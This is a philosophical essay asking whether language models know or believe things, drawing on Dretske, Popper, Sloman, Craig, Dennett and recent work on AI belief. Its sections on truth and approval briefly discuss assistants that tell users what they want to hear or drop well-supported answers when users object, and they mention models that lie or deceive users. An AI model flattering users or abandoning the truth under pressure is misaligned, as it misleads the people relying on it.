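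A slide rule delivers right results without calculating, but it takes a further argument to show that every computer is like a slide rule in this respect, and Bennett and Hacker's own account of knowledge seems to leave this open. If we recognise a complex ability by varied behaviour, then an agent that finds a fault in a program, explains it, repairs it and avoids it in the next file shows much of what we would look for in a human programmer. Bennett and Hacker could answer that the behaviour must be that of a living creature. They quote Wittgenstein's remark that we can ascribe sensation, sight or deafness only to human beings and to what resembles them in behaviour. But his remark concerns sensation and perception. An assistant resembles a person in conversation and not much else, and it is unclear how much resemblance knowing requires.

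Daniel Dennett wanted a middle course. He agreed that it would be wrong to credit a part of the brain with fully fledged belief. But he thought that parts of the brain do things so much like guessing and deciding that it makes sense to stretch the words. A small child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor, and in Dennett's view part of a brain can sort of believe that there is an open door a few feet ahead. (Carrie Figdor goes further and holds that such words can apply to parts of brains quite literally.)

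Bennett and Hacker accept what Dennett says about the child. She has a poor grasp of what a doctor is, but she says "Daddy is a doctor", and when someone asks where the doctor is, she points to her father's office. If she sees the cat run under the sofa, she goes to look for it there. A part of a brain can do none of this. They joke that it sort of believes things only in the sense that it is sort of an ocean, because it has waves. They also ask whether a half-belief gives a part of the brain a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action. Ascribing a half-belief explains nothing unless we know what follows from having one.

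Their remarks about the child help the case for language models. An assistant also makes statements and answers questions, and with the right tools it can look for a file where it has just said the file is, as the child looks for the cat. The argument against brain parts does not apply to a system that can do these things, but their question about half-beliefs still does. Anyone who says that a chatbot "sort of knows" geography should be able to say which of the usual consequences of knowing to expect from it.

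Dennett also recommended looking at extended senses of "know", such as Noam Chomsky's "cognize", his word for people's relation to the grammatical principles he takes to be common to all human languages. Bennett and Hacker are scathing about it. People who cognize a principle cannot state it, do not recognise it when they hear it, never learned it and could not teach it. Saying that an assistant knows where Burundi is would be a modest extension by comparison, because the assistant can state the fact, recognise it in other words and explain it to a child.

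### Knowledge without a knower

Bennett and Hacker do not dispute that books contain knowledge. Karl Popper developed this idea much further in "Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject", a 1967 lecture reprinted in *Objective Knowledge* (1972). He thought philosophers had concentrated too much on knowledge as a state of mind. In his view, knowledge also includes theories, problems and arguments, which exist independently of what anyone believes once people have formulated them. He imagined a disaster that destroys all machines and tools, and everyone's memory of how to make and use them. He argued that civilisation might recover before long if the libraries survived and people could still learn from them, but that recovery would take thousands of years if the libraries were destroyed too.

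Popper also gave the example of a computer that calculates and prints volumes of logarithms that nobody ever opens. He held that the figures are still objective knowledge, as long as somebody could in principle understand them.

In Popper's objective sense, an encyclopedia literally contains knowledge. "Knowledge" here refers to the book's content, which does not depend on anyone's state of mind. It does not follow that the book knows anything. Popper described his subject as knowledge without a knower, and he had no reason to say that a table of logarithms knows any logarithms. His objective knowledge even includes theories that scientists have refuted, whereas nobody can know something false.

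Much of what people say about language models makes sense in Popper's terms. If a model prints a correct proof that no one had thought of, it adds to objective knowledge, as the computer that produced the logarithms did, and a mathematician who reads the proof learns something. Whether the model knew the proof first is a separate question. It is less clear that the parameters contain objective knowledge before the model prints anything, since nobody can read them like a table. But people can get sentences by running the program, and Popper required only that understanding be possible in principle.

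In *Imagine the Possibilities*, the logician Mark Jago draws a related distinction between books and readers. If you tell someone that they have picked up your laptop by mistake, you expect them to check and give it back. By contrast, he points out, you cannot inform a book. A book contains information only in the sense that it could inform someone who read it. Language models do not fit neatly into this distinction. If a user types that a meeting has moved to Thursday, an assistant with access to the calendar may change the booking, which is more like telling a colleague than printing a sentence in a book. However, Jago expects information to lead to action only in someone with suitable desires, and it is doubtful that the assistant has any.

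### What a signal carries

Books can contain knowledge only because people have languages. The philosopher Fred Dretske wanted a notion of information that would also cover fingerprints, starlight and tracks in snow, which depend on something in the world whether or not anyone examines them. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines it using probability. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

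$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

where *k* is what the receiver already knows. A car's fuel gauge carries the information that there is some petrol left if, given the reading, it is certain that there is, and if this was not already certain without the reading. What the receiver knows can also increase what a signal carries. Suppose a chess player learns that the opponent's knight has not moved to one square. If the player knows that only one other square was free, the same message carries the information that the knight is there.

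A coincidental match is not enough for one thing to carry information about another. If two rooms both happen to be at 72 degrees Fahrenheit, the thermometer in the first carries no information about the second. Its reading would have been different if the first room had been colder, but the second room's temperature has no effect on it.

Dretske requires a probability of 1 because, with any lower threshold, a signal could carry two pieces of information without carrying their conjunction. Suppose the threshold were 0.9, and a signal made it 0.91 probable that a ball is red and 0.91 probable that it is large. If the two are independent, the probability that the ball is both is 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83. The signal would then carry the information that the ball is red and the information that it is large, but not the information that it is red and large.

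Passing information from one signal to another would cause a similar problem. Dretske thinks that if signal A carries the information that signal B has occurred, and B carries the information that there is a fire, then A must carry the information that there is a fire. He calls this the xerox principle. If each link in a chain of signals needed a probability of only 0.91, and any error destroyed the message, the probability would fall to about 0.83 after two links and 0.39 after ten. A threshold of 0.91 would also let someone have information without knowledge. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, even though the probability that it is red is 0.94.

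Dretske argues that a signal can be certain enough for this definition, even though the spring in a gauge can always break, because we hold some conditions fixed when we ask what information a signal carries. Similarly, we call a refrigerator empty although it is full of air. He admits that the choice of which conditions to hold fixed is partly a practical matter.

The xerox principle suggests how a language model's output could carry information about France. People write that Paris is the capital because it is, training adjusts the parameters to fit what people write, and the model answers "Paris". If the capital had been Lyon for the past century, the texts would have been different and so would the answer. Dretske's definition concerns the probability that Paris is the capital, given that the model answers "Paris", whereas the model computes the probability of the next token. For obscure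 facts, the answer may well not depend on the truth in this way. If the town a model names as a minor poet's birthplace doesn't depend on what the records said, its answer carries no information about the poet, even when it is right.

### What belief adds

By this definition thermometers and voltmeters carry information too, but Dretske does not credit them with knowledge. He defines knowledge, or at least perceptual knowledge, as belief caused by information. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times, pause and knock three times more. If this pattern makes you believe your friend has arrived, you know it, but not if any knock would have convinced you and someone else might have been at the door. A gullible man might believe anyone who told him there were three elephants in your garden, but if he goes out and sees them, he knows they are there. So a language model's mistakes on other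 subjects would not prevent it from knowing where Burundi is, provided it has beliefs and this one has the right kind of cause.

Dretske begins his account of belief with how much information a belief leaves out. You may see all 28 people in a room at a glance without believing that there are 28. A photograph of an apple shows its colour, its size and the bowl it is in, while the belief that it is an apple includes none of this. A program that recognises the letter A has to discard the size and slant of each example and reach the same internal state for all of them. Dretske would not say that the program recognised anything if it just passed on everything it received.

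The internal state must also acquire a certain role through learning. On a map, a patch of blue ink means water even where the mapmaker has made a mistake, because mapmakers use blue ink for that purpose. Nobody assigns purposes to the states of a child's brain. But adults teach a child what a bird is by showing the child birds and other things and correcting mistakes, until some internal state occurs consistently in response to birds. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same state has occurred in the wrong circumstances, and the child has a false belief. Dretske needs to allow for such mistakes because information, as he defines it, is always true. A person who counts tree rings may draw a false conclusion from them, but the rings themselves have no beliefs.

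Dretske was writing about brains, but the training of a language model looks rather like the kind of learning he described. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce its error on examples, and nobody decides in advance which internal state will respond to what. If a model answers "Berlin" however the question about Germany's capital is worded, it has also discarded the surplus detail in the wording. Fierro and colleagues worry about cases where the answer changes with the wording, which are cases where the model has not discarded that detail.

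It is much harder to say what role such a state has acquired. Dretske discusses a similar problem about water. Every sample a child learns from is water but also contains oxygen atoms, so why say the child has learned to recognise water and not oxygen? He would settle this by testing the child with rust and air, which contain oxygen but are not water. In a base model's training examples, the truth about France and the usual wording about France nearly always occur together, so the examples do not settle whether an internal state has acquired the role of carrying information about the country or about the words.

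One way to apply Dretske's test is to look at cases where the popular wording and the truth differ, such as misconceptions that people repeat more often than they correct. A state that followed the popular wording would probably be about text, while one that followed the truth would be a better candidate for a belief about the world. Mollo and Millière argue that further training could change the state's role. However, raters can only reward what they take to be accurate.

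### Information that matters to its user

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, begins *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (IJCAI 1985) by observing that filing cabinets contain information but understand nothing. He notes that activity alone is not enough for understanding, since photocopiers and card-sorting machines are active too. Bennett and Hacker compare computers with filing cabinets, but Sloman thinks that even a simple computer differs from a cabinet in an important way.

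Symbols in a computer affect what the computer does, whereas the papers in a filing cabinet have no such effect on the cabinet. For example, an instruction that includes the address of a memory location makes the computer do something to that location. Sloman takes this to be an elementary way for a symbol to refer to something *for the machine*, whatever people use it to mean. Similarly, a symbol means for a machine that something is true if, in certain contexts, it makes the machine do certain things only when that thing is true.

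Sloman lists many further conditions. A system that uses symbols more fully can combine them by rules, draw inferences, find and correct errors in what it has stored, extend its language, and form goals and plans. Ordinary computers of 1985 met some of these conditions without any AI program, and AI programs met others in a limited way. Sloman does not say how many are enough. In his view, "understanding" refers to a cluster of abilities, of which different people, animals and machines have different parts, and it is pointless to ask which part is real understanding. However, he does not judge by behaviour alone, since a huge table of prepared replies could pass a set of tests.

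One of Sloman's points supports Shanahan's requirement that a believer be able to check its words. In a computer that only manipulates ones and zeros, nothing makes 1 stand for "true" and 0 for "false". The logic works just as well if one swaps them throughout and also swaps "and" with "or". The two values have different roles when the machine checks what it has stored and rejects what fails. They also have different roles when it acts on what it has stored to satisfy its own desires, because true beliefs generally help with that and false ones do not.

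Sloman's second point goes the other way. He imagines a program that has cameras and mechanical arms, and a second program that lacks the parts for operating them and communicates only through a computer terminal, but is otherwise the same. He thinks the second program could still think about the same world, as a blind and paralysed person who talks and listens can. Other people's words connect it with things it cannot see, much as fossils connect a palaeontologist with extinct animals. This is encouraging for a system that learns about the world only from text. But the second program still has nearly all the internal workings of a machine that can see and act, while a language model has only what its training has produced. Experiments are needed to find out whether the two are comparable.

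Sloman adds that what people understand matters to them. For information to matter to a machine, the machine would need its own preferences and dislikes, and ways of forming new goals and weighing them against each other. If these developed through many years of its own experience, it would be hard to argue that they were really its programmer's. A machine without them might understand well enough to be "an utterly slavish servant", but he would not trust it to manage a large company or look after children.

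Agents that pursue only other people's goals are servants in this sense. On Sloman's view that limits their understanding without ruling it out. Knowledge seems to require even less. A clerk who does not care in the least whether the parcels arrive may still know exactly where they are. (The clerk presumably cares about something else, and it is harder to imagine a knower to whom nothing matters.)

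A word without a sharp boundary can still have clear cases. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet some men are plainly bald, and Sloman himself has no doubts about the filing cabinet. We learn more about a language model by checking his conditions one by one than by answering yes or no. A particular model may also satisfy so many of them, or so few, that the answer is obvious.

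### Informants and sources of information

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature*, Edward Craig (1990) asks why people have a concept of knowledge. He imagines a small community whose members depend on one another for information. Someone at the top of a tree can see whether a tiger is approaching the village, but the people below cannot. They need to pick out the right person to ask, and Craig hypothesizes that the concept of knowledge serves to mark good informants.

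*The genealogical method in epistemology* (Kusch and McKenna, 2018) describes a good informant at this stage as honest, available, and likely enough to be right for the inquirer's purposes. The informant can also give an answer that the inquirer understands and believes, and the inquirer can recognise the informant as a good one. These features are typical, not strictly required. Later, people recommend informants to others whose needs they do not know. They then want greater reliability and care less whether the informant is available to them personally, and so arrive at something like the ordinary concept of knowledge.

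People also learn from things that are not informants. When a colleague comes in with a dripping umbrella, you can work out that it is raining by looking at her, or she can tell you. In the first case she is only a source of information, like the umbrella. Craig connects knowledge with informants, not with mere sources. MacBain (2004), in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants*, explains that for Craig an informant is a "co-operating member of our species", who understands why the inquirer wants to know. A timetable gives the time of the last train, but a helpful person at the station might notice your suitcase and mention that the lift is broken.

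Philosophers have started to apply this distinction to AI. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers whether language models are like reliable clocks, from which people can learn the time without being told it, but suggests that some kinds of animal signalling may be a better comparison. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) begins with how people treat AI systems. People challenge an informant and consider whether the informant is sincere and in a position to know, but nobody treats a thermometer this way. According to the paper, treating something as an informant implicitly grants that it can make assertions. But this is weak evidence that it can, because people may be wrong to treat it that way. A user may also ask a chatbot "Are you sure?" simply because its second answer is sometimes better.

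By the standards of Craig's imaginary village, an assistant is easy to reach and understand, and many users believe what it says. But users have much more trouble recognising when it is a good informant, because it may give right and wrong answers in the same assured prose, whereas the villagers can see who is up the tree. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that generative AI does not meet the conditions for being a trustworthy source of information. That would be a good reason not to rely on it, but would not show that it lacks beliefs, since untrustworthy people have beliefs too.

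Craig's approach gives little reason to insist on the words "member of our species", which exclude every machine. If the concept of knowledge helps people find someone to ask, they have a reason to extend it to a machine that can play the same part in a conversation. When a user asks about the last train, an assistant can ask about luggage and check whether the lift is working, while an encyclopedia cannot cooperate even this much.

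Critics doubt that the purpose of the concept reveals so much about knowledge. Richard Feldman objects that someone who never tells anybody anything can still know a great deal. Jonathan Dancy points out that ill people want a healer they can recognise as one, but being recognisable is not part of being a doctor. Mikkel Gerken observes that someone who says Galileo knew in 1616 that the Earth orbits the Sun is not recommending Galileo as a person to ask.

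MacBain replies to Feldman that the silent knower ought to share the information, even if they never do. Kusch and McKenna allow that people may ascribe knowledge for several purposes, such as signalling that an inquiry is over. If they are right, saying "ask the chatbot, it knows" might direct someone to an answer but fail to serve other purposes, such as giving credit or blame.

Craig concludes, however, that a person who lacks the relevant belief does not really know and is only a potential source of information, even if they are useful to inquirers. Kate, who wrote "1603" in her history test and thought she was guessing, would be such a person if Radford is right that she did not believe it. A reader could learn the date from her paper, but she was in no position to tell anyone. On Craig's view, an assistant that is helpful, clear and nearly always right would still be only a source of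 information unless it believed its own answers.

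## What a stored state would need in order to be a belief

Philosophers disagree about what it would take for an assistant to believe its own answers. On one view, a state is a belief only if it is supposed to be true, so that being false makes it defective. Representationalists look for an internal state that stands for a fact and guides what the system does. Dispositionalists ask how the system tends to act and react, and interpretationists ask whether treating it as a believer explains its behaviour well. The same machine can count as a believer on one account but not on another, so it helps to apply each account to the same four cases: an encyclopedia, a base model, an assistant, and an imaginary machine that converses by looking up its replies.

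In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block explains how programmers could in principle make the lookup machine. They list everything a person could type within an hour, and next to each entry they write something his Aunt Bubbles might say in reply. Under each reply they list everything the person could type next, with one reply to each, and so on until the hour is up. The machine only has to find the person's remark in the list and print the reply. It would do as well as Aunt Bubbles in an hour's typed conversation, but Block thinks it would have the intelligence of a jukebox, because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance.

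Nobody could build this machine. A keyboard of 30 keys allows 30<sup>100</sup> possible remarks of 100 characters, or about 5 × 10<sup>147</sup>, and the observable universe contains only around 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A language model has far too few parameters to work this way. But the machine is still a useful test for theories of belief. If a theory implies that it has all of Aunt Bubbles's opinions, the theory has probably left something out. Block objects that looking up a reply is an unintelligent way to produce one, and he denies that this objection is prejudice against machines that work differently from people.

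### Truth as the standard

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out that people can learn facts from a dictionary, or learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, though neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. They therefore find it too simple to argue that language models have beliefs because they know many facts and whatever knows something believes it. They then grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of those states is a belief.

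Suppose one person imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant, and another believes they are one. If neither is a chef, only the second has made a mistake. The false belief might be useful by giving that person confidence in the kitchen, but it is still defective as a belief. Philosophers express this by saying that belief aims at truth.

A base model's training has a different aim, which is to assign the right probabilities to the next token. Many people write that Napoleon was unusually short, although he was about average height for his time. An internal state that leads the model to expect the word "short" after his name is doing what training shaped it to do. Hofweber and colleagues think the same holds if the model has built a world model, an internal picture of the things and people the text is about. If a false but simpler picture predicted the text better, training would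 favour it, and by the standard of training nothing would be wrong with it. A true picture would be there only because it helped with prediction. They conclude that base models do not generally have beliefs, even if their representations are true.

One difficulty is that evolution did not select human brains for truth either. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that it selected them for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth about some things. Hearts survived because they helped animals live and reproduce, but the function of a heart is still to pump blood. Similarly, training may have kept an internal state because it helped predict text by registering where Burundi is. Its function might then be to register that location, and it would be defective if it registered the wrong one.

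Hofweber and colleagues could answer that training rewards matching the text even when the text is false. But evolution sometimes favours error too. An animal that flees from ten harmless shadows and one hawk may outlive an animal with better judgement, and we would still say that it was mistaken about the shadows. So although their argument shows that training did not reward truth as such, it does not quite show that no state produced by training has truth as its standard.

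Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that chatbots have minds, claim that training on ordinary text is enough to make a model aim at truth. They argue that millions of people wrote that text intending to say something true, and that training passes this aim on by strengthening the weights that fit the text and weakening the others. However, the text also includes novels, advertisements and lies, and training rewards a model for imitating these too. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish text that merely happens to be true from text that somebody selected for its truth. They think a model trained on the second kind might well have beliefs, because truthfulness would be part of the model's purpose.

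The encyclopedia does surprisingly well by this standard. Its editors meant the entries to be true, so an entry that put Burundi north of Rwanda would be defective, though the same sentence in a fantasy novel would not be. But the encyclopedia has no beliefs, so having truth as a standard cannot be enough for belief, though it may be necessary. The lookup machine does worse. Its programmers chose replies that sound like Aunt Bubbles, so if she is bad at geography, they should put a wrong answer about Burundi in the table.

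### Truth and approval

During an assistant's further training, human raters may reward answers for being truthful as well as helpful, concise or elegant. Hofweber and colleagues think this can change what the model's internal states are for. If training selects states for their contribution to truthful answers, truth becomes part of the states' standard of correctness, and they can become beliefs. Connecting a model to a camera might have a similar effect.

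But raters can reward only what they take to be true, a problem that Hofweber and colleagues mention and leave for later work. If the raters think that Napoleon was very short, they will reward that false answer, and a model that gives it has done what this training encouraged. Herrmann and Levinstein say that such training makes models better at "telling users what they want to hear". If approval is the real standard, an answer succeeds whenever it pleases the rater, even if it is false.

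Children are in a similar position, though. Parents who believe that Napoleon was tiny will praise a child for saying so, and the child then has a false belief about Napoleon, not a correct one about how to please parents. This is natural to say because the child may later read a good biography and change their mind, whatever the parents think. So if an assistant gives up a well-supported answer as soon as a user objects, approval looks like the standard, but truth is a better candidate if the assistant keeps to the evidence despite the user's displeasure.

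The kind of reward matters too. A rater who looks up the answer before marking it comes closer to rewarding truth than one who relies on impressions. When developers reward a model because its program passes a set of tests or its sum is correct, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion at that point. Truth might therefore become the standard for an assistant's states about arithmetic while approval remains the standard for its verdicts on users' poems. On this account, whether an assistant has beliefs may depend on the subject.

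The philosopher Emma Borg has a related worry. She thinks the norm for a language model's output is plausibility, not truth, so the output is meaningful but does not assert anything. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are also biased and irrational and talk a lot of nonsense. But Borg's point concerns what counts as an error, not how many errors models make, so this reply does not answer it. Even output with no false sentences might not assert anything, just as a novelist can write true sentences about London without asserting them.

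### Strength of belief

People believe some things more firmly than others, and philosophers call the strength of a belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, a credence. A language model's probabilities are not credences as they stand, because they concern which token comes next. Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to get from one to the other. Ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that amount to "yes". Call this sum *as*(*p*), for assent. Do the same for the replies that amount to "no", and call that sum *ds*(*p*), for dissent. The model's credence in *p* is then

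$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Suppose the question is whether Burundi is south of Rwanda. The model gives a total probability of 0.60 to "yes", "indeed" and similar replies, 0.15 to forms of "no", and 0.25 to replies that avoid the question. Its credence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15), or 0.80. The formula leaves out the evasive replies because they neither affirm nor deny that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

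Now suppose that the same procedure gives a credence of 0.35 that Burundi is *not* south of Rwanda. The two credences add up to 1.15, although the laws of probability require them to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues would not blame a base model for this, since it learned from text that contradicts itself. But they think it is a fault in a model that aims at truth, and they rely on an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. It measures inaccuracy by taking the distance between each credence and the truth (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one), squaring the distances and adding them up:

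| Credences in *p* and not-*p* | Inaccuracy if *p* is true | Inaccuracy if *p* is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.35 | 0.1625 | 1.0625 |
| 0.725 and 0.275 | 0.15125 | 1.05125 |

The second pair adds up to 1 and is closer to the truth wherever Burundi is. Joyce proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey those laws and are more accurate whatever the facts are. A believer who aims at truth therefore has a reason to avoid the first pair.

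The formula measures only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, so it would give the wrong result for a model that lies. Millière and Buckner report a more basic objection from Keeling and Street, who see an intractable "bridging problem" between the probability of some words and confidence in the claim they express. The lookup machine, for example, always prints the same reply to the same remark, so by the formula it would be completely certain of everything it answers with "yes". The formula may be a good measure of how strongly a system believes something, but only if we already have reason to think the system has beliefs.

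### A state that represents and guides

An economist can find out which of two things a person thinks more likely by offering a choice between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is. Herrmann and Levinstein think this would not work on a language model, which cannot receive the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can read and change every number inside a model, which they cannot do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output. They give four conditions for calling such a state belief-like, and a state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

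The first condition is accuracy. The marks should mostly be right where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. A reasonable believer can be wrong, especially if someone has lied to it, but Herrmann and Levinstein prefer truth to reasonableness because it is easier to test and because true beliefs would help explain why models succeed. A fair test has to use settled facts, but these share other properties, such as being easy to verify online and being believed by most Westerners. A state that marked sentences as widely believed would therefore pass the test just as well.

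Coherence requires the marks to be consistent with each other. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same mark as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and the mark for "Paris is in France and Proust was French" should be consistent with the marks for its two halves. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. For example, no one knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the sentence "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd" should be marked true. Early methods for reading off a model's beliefs failed a simple version of this test because they did not work on sentences containing "not".

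A state is uniform if it works in the same way for every subject, so that a method developed on sentences about cities also works on sentences about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include uniformity partly for the investigator's convenience. If a model tracked the truth differently in each domain, it would have beliefs in a sense, but they would be hard to find. Failing this condition is therefore weak evidence against belief, and nobody requires human brains to meet it.

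The last condition is that the model uses the state. For example, a model asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a walk in the rain might recommend the umbrella. Researchers could then alter the internal state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, so that it marks the sentence as false. If the model then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that its first answer depended on the state. The test is harder to apply in practice because the effect of a belief on behavior depends on the believer's goals. Even a model trying to deceive its user would do better with true beliefs than with false ones.

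An encyclopedia meets the first three conditions fairly well. Its entries are accurate and mostly consistent, and anyone who reads English can decode them all in the same way. But it fails the fourth, because nothing the encyclopedia does depends on the content of its entries. The lookup machine also fails the fourth. One reply in its table recommends an umbrella and another says that umbrellas keep people dry, but a programmer could change either without changing the other, because no single state underlies both.

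A base model could in principle meet all four conditions, since none of them depends on what the training was for. This makes the account easier for base models to satisfy than the one based on truth as a standard. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any actual model meets the conditions, and think that if none does, it would not be very useful to say that models have beliefs.

### From representing to acting

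Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take their conditions from rival philosophical theories of representation. According to these theories, an internal state represents something in the world only if it

- carries information about that thing;
- affects what the system does;
- takes part in recognisable reasoning;
- belongs to a structure that mirrors the structure of what it represents;
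- results from some process of selection, such as evolution or learning.

They argue that language models satisfy every one of these.

Their main example is a model that Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. It learned only from lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without being given the rules or a description of the board. The researchers trained a separate program to work out from the model's internal numbers whether each square was black, white or empty, and the program was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When they changed the numbers for a square, the model predicted moves that suited the altered board. The model also did equally well on games with an opening move that was missing from its training, so it had not just memorised games.

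Patel and Pavlick found similar evidence about colour. They gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, a few examples matching names for shades of red to numerical colour codes. The model could then match names for shades of blue to their codes, which suggests that it had already learned how the colours are related.

However, Millière and Buckner report later work suggesting that the Othello model has no single consistent representation of the board. It seems to combine many local rules, some of which conflict. Othello is also a closed world with a few exact rules, and whether models represent the structure of the real world in the same way is more controversial. There is strong evidence that models have some internal representations, but less reason to think that these form one coherent view of the world.

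Belief requires more than representation, because imagining also represents. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that nearly every theory of belief and desire also requires dispositions to act. Believing that there is beer in the fridge is partly being disposed to do what would get you what you want if there were beer there. They find the evidence that language models have such dispositions less clear. A model that only produces text can take few actions, and its output may not be stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of it. They think that language models' behaviour in games suggests the kind of planning that goes with beliefs and desires, but is not decisive.

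Goldstein and Levinstein also consider an objection based on the work of the philosopher Grace Helton, who argues that nobody can have a belief without being able to change it in response to strong evidence. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it might seem unable to change its mind. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that its temporary internal states do change during a conversation, as it takes in corrections and examples. They suggest that a model might then have occurrent beliefs, in its temporary states, but no standing beliefs in its parameters. This would make it an odd believer by human standards, and would also concede a good deal to the encyclopedia comparison, because the facts stored in the parameters would not be beliefs until the model used them in a conversation.

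### Dispositions and cases in between

According to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, to believe something is to fit a certain profile well enough, where the profile covers what a person tends to do, say, feel and conclude. The belief does not have to be a particular thing stored in the head. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will usually say so if asked, go to the fridge when they want one, be surprised if the shelf is empty, and conclude that there is no need to go to the shop. The profile allows for exceptions, so a person who denies having any beer to avoid sharing it with a neighbour may still believe that it is there.

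People often fit only part of the profile. One of Schwitzgebel's examples is gradual forgetting. A person who once knew the surname of a college acquaintance may reach a stage where they can pick it out of a list but cannot recall it unaided, and later they may not recognize it either. At some point, it is wrong to say either that they believe the name is such-and-such or that they do not. Schwitzgebel calls such cases "in between". He thinks that once we have described which of the dispositions the person has, there is no further fact about whether they really believe it. Kate, who wrote "1603" and felt that she was guessing, could be another case.

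An encyclopedia has none of these dispositions. The lookup machine has all the verbal ones for an hour, but it never goes to a fridge, draws a conclusion or is surprised. A base model will continue a geographer's lecture with the claim that the Earth is round, and a flat-earther's pamphlet with the claim that it is flat. It is disposed to produce whichever claim suits the text, so it fits neither the profile of someone who believes that the Earth is round nor that of someone who denies it.

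An assistant is an in-between case. It will probably say where Burundi is however the user words the question, mention some of the consequences, and take them into account when planning a journey. With the right tools, it may also book the bus. But it may abandon the answer when a user objects, and its ability to print "How surprising!" is poor evidence that it feels surprise. Describing the assistant as "in between" is useful to a user if the description comes with a list of what the assistant will and will not do.

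How far an assistant could go beyond this depends on whether the profile includes feelings. If it does, a system that cannot feel anything can never fit it completely. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) questions including feelings, on the grounds that Schwitzgebel gives no argument that doing so explains more than an account limited to other dispositions. If feelings are left out, an agent that reasons and acts on what it has found out could fit most of the profile.

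*AI Wellbeing* also considers agents that keep written records of what they have observed and what they plan to do. David Lewis proposed collecting the commonplaces about belief and desire, such as that people do what they think will get them what they want, and checking whether anything in a system fits them. Developers design these agents' records to fit such commonplaces, so on Lewis's approach the agents would seem to have beliefs. Each agent includes the program that reads its records, whereas a note saying that there is beer in the fridge does nothing until somebody reads it. A theorist who thinks belief requires something more like the internal organisation of a human mind may still refuse to call the records beliefs.

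### The intentional stance and the thermostat

Dennett bases his account of belief on three ways of predicting what a thing will do. One could in principle predict a chess computer's next move by tracing the currents in its circuits, which Dennett calls taking the physical stance. Someone who knew the program could take the design stance and work out what the computer would do if it functioned as intended. Most opponents instead take the intentional stance, which means supposing that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and asking what a rational player would do. Dennett holds that a thing has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and over a wide range, and that there is nothing more to having them. He does not require any internal state that resembles a sentence.

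In 1979, the computer scientist John McCarthy applied a similar idea to a thermostat. He suggested that it can have three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or all right. He wanted a simple case to start from, much as mathematicians find it convenient to count zero and one as numbers, though he did not think anyone needed to talk of beliefs to understand a thermostat. He expected such talk to be most useful for machines whose workings people only partly understood.

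Many philosophers regard the thermostat as a reason to reject the whole approach. John Searle objected that the study of the mind begins from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that implies otherwise must be false. The approach may seem to lead to even stranger results. Dennett himself considered a lectern. We could correctly predict that it will stay where it is by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there.

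Attributing beliefs to a lectern predicts nothing new, because everyone could already predict that it would not move. The same goes for an encyclopedia. The thermostat is a little harder, since "it thinks the room is cold" does predict that the heating will come on, but a single sentence about the switch predicts this too. If belief requires that the intentional stance predict much more than any other explanation of similar simplicity, as Lederman and Mahowald suppose, then thermostats have no beliefs. Dennett preferred to treat the difference between a thermostat and a person as one of degree. On that view, "the thermostat has beliefs" is less shocking than it sounds, but also less informative. "The assistant has beliefs" is also less informative until we know how far along the scale the assistant is.

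The lookup machine is a more serious problem, because treating it as Aunt Bubbles would predict its replies very well. Some philosophers accept such consequences. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that an artifact can have a mind if its inputs and outputs are organised like those of a human brain, whatever goes on inside. Interpretationists who want to exclude the machine can say that the programmers' beliefs explain its replies better. The machine replies as Aunt Bubbles would because the programmers worked out what she would say, just as a character in a play says what the playwright decided. This explanation is less convincing for a language model, because no one decided in advance how it would answer a new question.

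A base model is hard to interpret as a single believer because its apparent opinions change with the text. We can predict its output better by asking what the supposed writer of the text believes. The intentional stance works much better for assistants. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found that a single inferred degree of belief predicts many different choices by the most capable models. An interpretationist has good reason to count that as evidence of belief, but someone who thinks beliefs must be held to a standard of truth, or must be a particular kind of internal state, will want more evidence.

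| Requirement | Encyclopedia | Lookup machine | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth is the standard | Yes, because of its editors | No | Doubtful | Perhaps, on some subjects |
| An internal state represents the fact and guides output | No | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| It is disposed to act, think and feel as a believer would | No | In speech only | Hardly | In between |
| Treating it as a believer explains what it does | No | Yes, unless its origin or workings count | Not as a single believer | Often, especially with tools |

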